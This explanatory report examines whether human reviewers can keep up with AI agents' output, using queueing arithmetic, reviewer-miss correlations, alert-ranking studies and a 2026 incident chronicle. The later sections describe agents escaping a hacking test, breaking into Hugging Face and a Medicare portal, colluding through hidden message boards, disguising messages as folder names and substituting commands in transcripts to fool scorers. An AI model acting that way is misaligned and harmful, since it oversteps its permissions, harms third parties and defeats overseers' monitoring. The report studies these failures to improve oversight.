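Researchers can also separate the effect of how much information a prompt contains from the effect of how it presents that information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four displays. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other linked them to show the combined effect of the agent's actions. If people do better with the linked display, extra facts can't be the reason.

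For finished code, one question could resolve many of the unclear cases. The researchers could ask people who missed the refund defect what the balance should be after a charge and an equal refund. Those who say "zero" knew enough to recognise the defect but didn't think to test for it or didn't bother. Anyone who can't answer would have missed it however carefully they looked.

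## Can reviewers keep pace with the work?

A programmer who knows enough to test a refund still needs time to run the test. If agents produce more work than people can check, hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, just as hiring more guards would fill the empty posts at federal buildings. But hiring helps less with threats that every reviewer finds hard to see, and the work can grow faster than the number of people available to review it.

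### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose one reviewer needs an average of 10 minutes per item and can therefore clear 6 an hour. Items arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (6 − λ) hours.

| Items arriving per hour | One reviewer | Two reviewers sharing the queue |
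|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 13 minutes |
| 6 | no limit | 13 minutes |
| 10 | no limit | 33 minutes |
| 12 | no limit | no limit |

At 5 items an hour, the reviewer has nothing to do for a sixth of the day, yet the average item takes an hour from arrival to completion. This happens because items arrive in clumps, and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to review items that haven't arrived yet. A manager who notices the idle time and sends over one more item an hour will create a backlog that keeps growing.

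The model assumes that items arrive independently of each other. If the agents all finished their overnight jobs at eight in the morning, waits would be longer than it predicts. Agents that wait for approval lose working time, but if they continue without it, a harmful change can do damage until somebody finishes reading it.

At 5 items an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average time an item takes to clear review, including waiting, from an hour to 12 minutes. But two reviewers can't keep up with 12 items an hour, just as one couldn't keep up with 6, so the number of reviewers has to grow roughly in proportion to the agents' output.

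The reviewer could also hurry. If 6 items arrive each hour, one person spending 5 minutes on each would bring the average down to 10 minutes, but might miss more threats. Hurrying can still be the better choice, for example when 12 items arrive each hour. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each can examine only half of them, and with a hit rate of 0.80 will catch 40% of the threats. A reviewer who examines all 12 at 5 minutes each will catch more as long as their hit rate stays above 0.40. Extra time also helps little if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for, as with the class-times defect in *Looks Fine to Me*.

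### Why a second reviewer may add little

The two reviewers in the table read different items. An employer could instead have both of them read everything, which would not shorten the queue but should catch more threats. If each reviewer misses a share m of the threats, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m).

Two independent reviewers who each miss half the threats will both miss 25%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, they will both miss 37.5%.

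A correlation of 0.5 could arise if a quarter of the threats are obvious to everyone, a quarter are invisible to everyone, and each reviewer has an even chance of catching any of the rest. Adding reviewers would then help only with the last group.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31.3% |
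| 10 | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Code reviewers' misses could easily be this closely correlated. In the same study, 3 of 12 people missed the refund defect and 11 of 12 missed the class-times defect. If two such people separately review a program that is equally likely to contain either defect, they will both miss it about 45% of the time, not the 34% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates. The difference in difficulty between the defects is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.46. Most pairs of defects probably differ less in difficulty than these two.

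Pairs do better when misses are mostly due to chance. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 blurred images for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small patch at a time. A tenth of the images contained an E, and a coloured frame warned people who were slow. In the first experiment, some people worked alone and others believed they were working in a pair, though neither partner could see the other's marks.

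People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9%. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%. The pairs exceeded that because each member found somewhat more targets (50% and 46%) than people working alone, though this difference could be due to chance. At those higher rates, independent pairs would have found about 73%, so the members' misses were close to independent. That makes sense for this task, since everyone knows what the target, an E, looks like and can miss one by moving the mouse too fast. The pairs spent about twice as much total time per image and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

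In the second experiment, a script marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. The second inspector saw these marks presented as the first inspector's. Second inspectors spent less time per image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but pairs still found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone.

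Pairs have done worse when supervising automation. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone, possibly because each left the checking to the other.

Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a drug dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes research in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double checks to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to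 say whether they reduce errors in general.

An employer who pays for a second reviewer should hide the first reviewer's verdict until both have finished. Choosing a second reviewer with different knowledge would also help, such as a security specialist to follow a programmer.

### Twice the code per developer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

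AI use may not explain all of the increase in pull requests, since the study's main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers' workload depends on the total, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
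|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human review increased between early 2025 and April 2026, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since sound code needs no comment.

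The company's own measures showed little sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden surge in failures bad enough for someone to notice and undo. It says much less about silent defects, because

revert rate = share of changes that are defective × share of defects noticed × share of those undone.

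If the share of defective changes doubles and the share of defects that people notice halves, the revert rate stays the same. Developers may also patch a bad change instead of reverting it, or find the problem a year later. Even if the share of defective changes stayed constant, three times as many changes would bring three times as many defects.

He and his colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix involved the same files as the AI-written code, and they accept that their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Planting defects in the code would have tested the reviewing better.

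This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but others report similar pressure. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That figure counts lines of code, so it overstates the growth in review work if AI writes more lines for the same job. Still, The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI says its researchers often run several coding agents at once.

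Review becomes the bottleneck when only the writing gets faster. If a feature takes 40 hours to write and 10 to review, writing it ten times faster cuts the total from 50 hours to 14, and review takes 10 of those. Any further savings must come mainly from review, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut it.

Studies of other projects give a mixed picture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that reviewers at 224 organisations came to write fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed signs of AI. Pull requests written with AI usually got fewer reviews, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software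 Development?* (2026), people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, which could mean that they reviewed carelessly or that the changes were smaller. However, pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones, which suggests that reviewers were paying attention to them.

### Alert overload and ranking by risk

Security teams have faced this problem for decades. Their software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, and an analyst has to decide whether it is an attack. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tool on a real company's network raised 15,060 alerts in a week. Reviewing them at 10 minutes each would take about 63 full-time analysts. Even at one minute each, it would take about six, and the company also ran other tools.

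Reviewers find nothing in nearly all the alerts they check. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At one minute per alert, an analyst there would work for about four weeks, on average, to reach one linked to an attack.

Instead of hiring dozens of analysts, a company can rank the alerts and have people read from the top. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that scores each alert on five simple clues:

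- how severe the rule that raised it is;
- how many alerts the same machine raised within a minute;
- how many different kinds of alert it raised within an hour;
- how rare this kind of alert is;
- whether it breaks a regular pattern, since harmless automatic jobs tend to repeat on schedule.

A weighted score combined the clues, with the weights set on seven collections of alerts and tested on an eighth. The table shows how many true alerts an analyst would find by reading only the highest-scoring tenth of each of two collections. The last column gives the average number in a random tenth.

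| True and false alerts | Combined score | Severity alone | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 true, 9,142 false | 43 | 28.6 | 4.4 |
| 51 true, 1,768 false | 50 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

In the first collection, the analyst would still read about 919 alerts to find 43 real ones. But nearly 5% of those alerts would be real, up from 0.5%, which should also help reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

Most companies should expect worse results than these. Seven of the eight collections came from test networks with simulated users, and the method did noticeably worse on one of them. A rule had already raised every true alert, so ranking can't help with an attack that no rule detects. An attacker who knows the method could spread the steps of an attack over several hours. The best version also uses alerts from the half hour after each one, so it can't rank an alert until that time has passed.

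The study did not cover AI agents, but some of the clues might apply to them. An agent that reads a password file, opens a new network connection and edits a log within the same hour would stand out because it sets off several kinds of alerts. Reviewers who look for that variety might miss an agent that deletes a database with one familiar command.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many people who use agents have dealt with the volume by no longer approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

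Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting routine steps run without stopping to approve them, watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, since a person who isn't answering prompts about harmless commands has more time to notice a bad one.

The same figures could also reflect weaker supervision. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt the agent, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people were paying less attention than before. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

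People's reasons for interrupting Claude fit both readings. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is real supervision. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 19% because the user had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups.

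Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, or because they had stopped checking its work. These figures can't show which, because none of them measures the share of mistakes that staff caught.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who connect to Claude through their own software, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A long task has more steps to approve, so the work that is hardest to judge may also get the least checking per step.

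### Sampling, ranking, slower agents and fewer permissions

An organisation that can't hire enough reviewers has to choose which items to leave unreviewed or which work its agents won't do. Suppose agents produce 12 items an hour, one in a hundred is harmful, and there is one reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80. The reviewer takes on 5 items an hour, which keeps the average delay to an hour. The table compares the options over 1,000 hours. It assumes that ranking the items puts 90% of the harmful ones among those the reviewer reads, and that a hurried reviewer spends 4 minutes on each item and has a hit rate of 0.50.

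| Approach | Items produced per hour | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random 5 of 12 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Hurry through all 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Read the 5 that rank riskiest | 12 | 86 | 34 |
| Slow the agents to 5 items an hour | 5 | 40 | 10 |

Random sampling catches the fewest problems here, but it is the only option that doesn't depend on a good ranking, reviewers who spot problems quickly or managers who tolerate delays. A company that ranks items by risk should still audit some low-ranked ones at random, or it won't find out when the ranking stops working.

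Slowing the agents leaves the fewest harmful items undetected, partly because the agents produce fewer of them. It also cuts output by more than half, which is hard to justify for drafts and prototypes but may be reasonable for changes to a hospital's records. A company could slow the agents only for work like the hospital records, and have them pause whenever more than a few items are waiting for review.

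Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what people need to check. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if the reviewer is too busy to check its work. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people had to approve only those, 10,000 actions would produce about 80 requests, or roughly 13 hours of work at 10 minutes each. The 0.8% figure comes from Claude's judgment of single actions, so it may miss harm that builds up over several steps.

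The remaining actions can be undone only for a limited time. A reviewer who is a day behind can restore deleted files if the company keeps them for a week, but not if it keeps them for an hour.

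## How unauthorized actions by AI agents were discovered in 2026

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI found out on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later. If a company keeps deleted files for only a week, it can't use them to repair damage it discovers that late. Other incidents that year came to light within days.

The table separates discovery, when somebody learned what had happened, from disclosure, when they told the people affected or the public. A dash marks anything we can't state with confidence.

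| Incident | Action | Discovery | Who discovered it | How | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages on an internal OpenAI server | From 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team | — | August |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 13 July | Hugging Face | AI sorting of security data | 16 July |
| The same breach, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | Security alert, then matching credentials | 21 July |
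| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI | Review of past runs | 10 September (government), 24 September (public) |
| Posts on a German wiki | — | OpenAI: —; outsiders: by 4 September | OpenAI, and separately outside researchers | Outsiders used the wiki's edit history | 4 September, by the outsiders |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July |
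| Google's security test | May | — | — | — | September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | — | — | — | September |

### Warnings that people saw and set aside

The breach of Hugging Face began with a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could attack software. The test ran in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, but the agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

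In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists signals that its staff had received before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
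- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the holes they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" the warnings. "Failed to act on" is more accurate than "missed", because staff investigated both alerts and on 27 June understood roughly what the agents were doing, but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something, so signs of an attack may have looked like normal work. If this guess is right, the responders had an understandable reason for being strict about what would justify stopping the test, and training them to recognise network scans would not have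 helped.

Communication was part of the problem on 5 July. On-call responders had found the message board more than a week earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of it or of its significance. Those leaders had the authority to keep the tests shut down.

The alert that led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of another machine and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

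Hugging Face had been quicker. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July and it cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts its security data and separates real signals from daily noise. The 11th was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

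The company also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run itself. A company that plans to rely on an AI model to review logs in an emergency should check in advance that the model will process such material.

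When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. The companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack that day because each could check its evidence against the other's.

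Gaps in monitoring and loose permissions were also at fault. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research. Its agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, which let them leave messages for each other. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it is judging the monitor on an incident it already knows about, and the claim means little without a false alarm rate. Staff also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

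Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity that triggered it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes them more likely to pause when unsure, but it also interrupts some harmless experiments.

According to OpenAI's figures, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A small team of reviewers could have covered nearly all the tasks discussed by reading only the runs on the unsolved tasks, about a fifth of the total.

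### Eighty-four days to report a break-in

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research public spending on medicine. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It read non-public files, though the government believes it reached no personal data.

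OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 to tell the government. It found the break-in during a review of past model activity that began after the Hugging Face breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of runs. There is no sign that a person looked at this run in June and misjudged it, so the delay suggests that too few runs were being checked, not that reviewers lacked skill or attention.

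The Australian government missed the break-in too. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent access before it got in. Ordinary software can look for a run of refusals followed by a success. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wants investigators to find out why government systems didn't detect the break-in.

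Documents released in November show that the Australian government was slow to act on OpenAI's warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check the following afternoon. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. These delays are embarrassing, but much shorter than the 84 days that passed before OpenAI sent the email.

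OpenAI says it now detects and reports such incidents faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. That is a large improvement if it lasts, but the evidence is a single case described by the company, which needed to show it had improved.

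The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including a time limit for reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the length of the limit is still unclear. If the clock starts when a company discovers a breach, the rule would shorten the 30 days between discovery and reporting but not the 54 days before discovery. It could also discourage companies from looking for breaches. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would help, but not with breaches that companies haven't looked for.

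### What outsiders found

Some of OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

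*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about its agents' use of the wiki for weeks, so the company's supervisors had found the problem. The public learned of it only because the wiki kept its own history. The wiki suddenly had 17,000 new posts, and anyone looking at it could have seen that something was wrong without any special skill.

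The last three rows of the table are less informative. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest occurred about three months or more before the announcement. The misconfiguration suggests a fault in permissions, because the agents could do things the testers thought they had ruled out. It is unclear how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed.

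An Anthropic manager later told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. How reassuring this is depends on how well the search could recognise such cases, which the company could test by planting a few in the records.

Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). Google confirmed the incident in September. OpenAI stopped the training run in the last row after an incident on 20 September. Attributing either case to skill, attention, coverage or permissions would require knowing how people discovered it.

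### What the agents hid

In the Hugging Face case, agents did a good deal of research into how to alter the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had learned to make one command appear in a transcript while running a different one. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained such a substitution, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the transcripts and the logs are separate records. In that case, a company whose reviewers read only transcripts would still have reason to worry about these substitutions.

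The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, but an altered transcript will also mislead a person who reads it. In July the agents also wrote their messages as folder names, so a reviewer looking for messages inside files would have missed them.

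The AI agents' attempts at unauthorized actions were discovered because the agents discussed them quite openly in their written reasoning. Supervisors can't count on this in future, because OpenAI says the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

The accounts of the Medicare break-in describe no attempt to hide anything. An agent that behaves openly can still go undetected for weeks if nobody reads its log.

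Even people who knew what they were looking for found the Hugging Face records hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Reading the 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would have taken one person about five working weeks. The two investigations also reached different conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

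### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in which a person did stop the harm. The maintainer of a shared software project, who decides which changes to accept, was pressed through false identities to accept harmful code. The maintainer, who had no part in the institute's work, rejected it.

This is good evidence that human supervision can work against an AI agent. It worked here partly because a maintainer usually knows the project well and can read the proposed code without relying on the agent's description of it. The code also has no effect on the project until the maintainer accepts it. OpenAI's responders had none of these advantages on 19 July, when the agents kept working while people investigated.

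False identities threaten any project that relies on several people agreeing. If one agent can submit code and also pose as three strangers who praise it, the maintainer can't treat their agreement as evidence that the code is good. Maintainers can protect a project by counting only the opinions of people they already know.

One refusal is very little evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. If someone catches the only threat they face, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate still extends down to 2.5%. An agent can also try other projects. If it approached 20, and each maintainer independently had a 90% chance of refusing such code, the chance that all 20 refused would be about 12%.

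Testers therefore shouldn't count on the maintainer's vigilance as a safeguard in the next test. OpenAI lists one of the institute's evaluations among several in which its models exceeded the intended limits, and says the institute was running it with internet access. Testers can restrict that access before they start, and an outsider who maintains a software project shouldn't have to compensate if they fail to do so.

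### What the record leaves out

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. A list drawn up on 10 August would have included the Hugging Face breach but not the Medicare break-in, which happened three weeks earlier. The delays in the table probably understate how long such actions go unnoticed, because the ones that take longest to find aren't there yet. Nobody can use the table to calculate the share of unauthorized actions that are detected, just as nobody can calculate the federal guards' detection rate from only the items they found.

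The list also omits most cases in which supervision worked. A programmer who refuses a dangerous command has nothing to disclose, and the maintainer's refusal became public only because the institute reported it. The list therefore can't show that human supervisors usually fail.

Most of the cases arose in tests or training, often with safeguards off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model was more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside its task when it ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. Customers' agents may do this far less often per task, but a hundred times as many tasks would cancel out the difference. OpenAI could also search its records of billions of runs months after they happened. A customer who keeps an agent's log for a week couldn't have found the Medicare break-in that way.

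The companies wrote much of the record themselves. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach, so the list of early warnings is OpenAI's own. The list is believable because it reflects poorly on the company. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged in a letter to OpenAI that its agents had done more to evade monitoring than the company had disclosed, and cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent tried to deceive people.

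Companies can at least test their controls on known incidents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had earlier misbehaved, and its new controls caught far more of the harmful actions. Like a covert test, replaying incidents covers only known threats, so a company would also need to randomly audit runs in which nothing seemed wrong.
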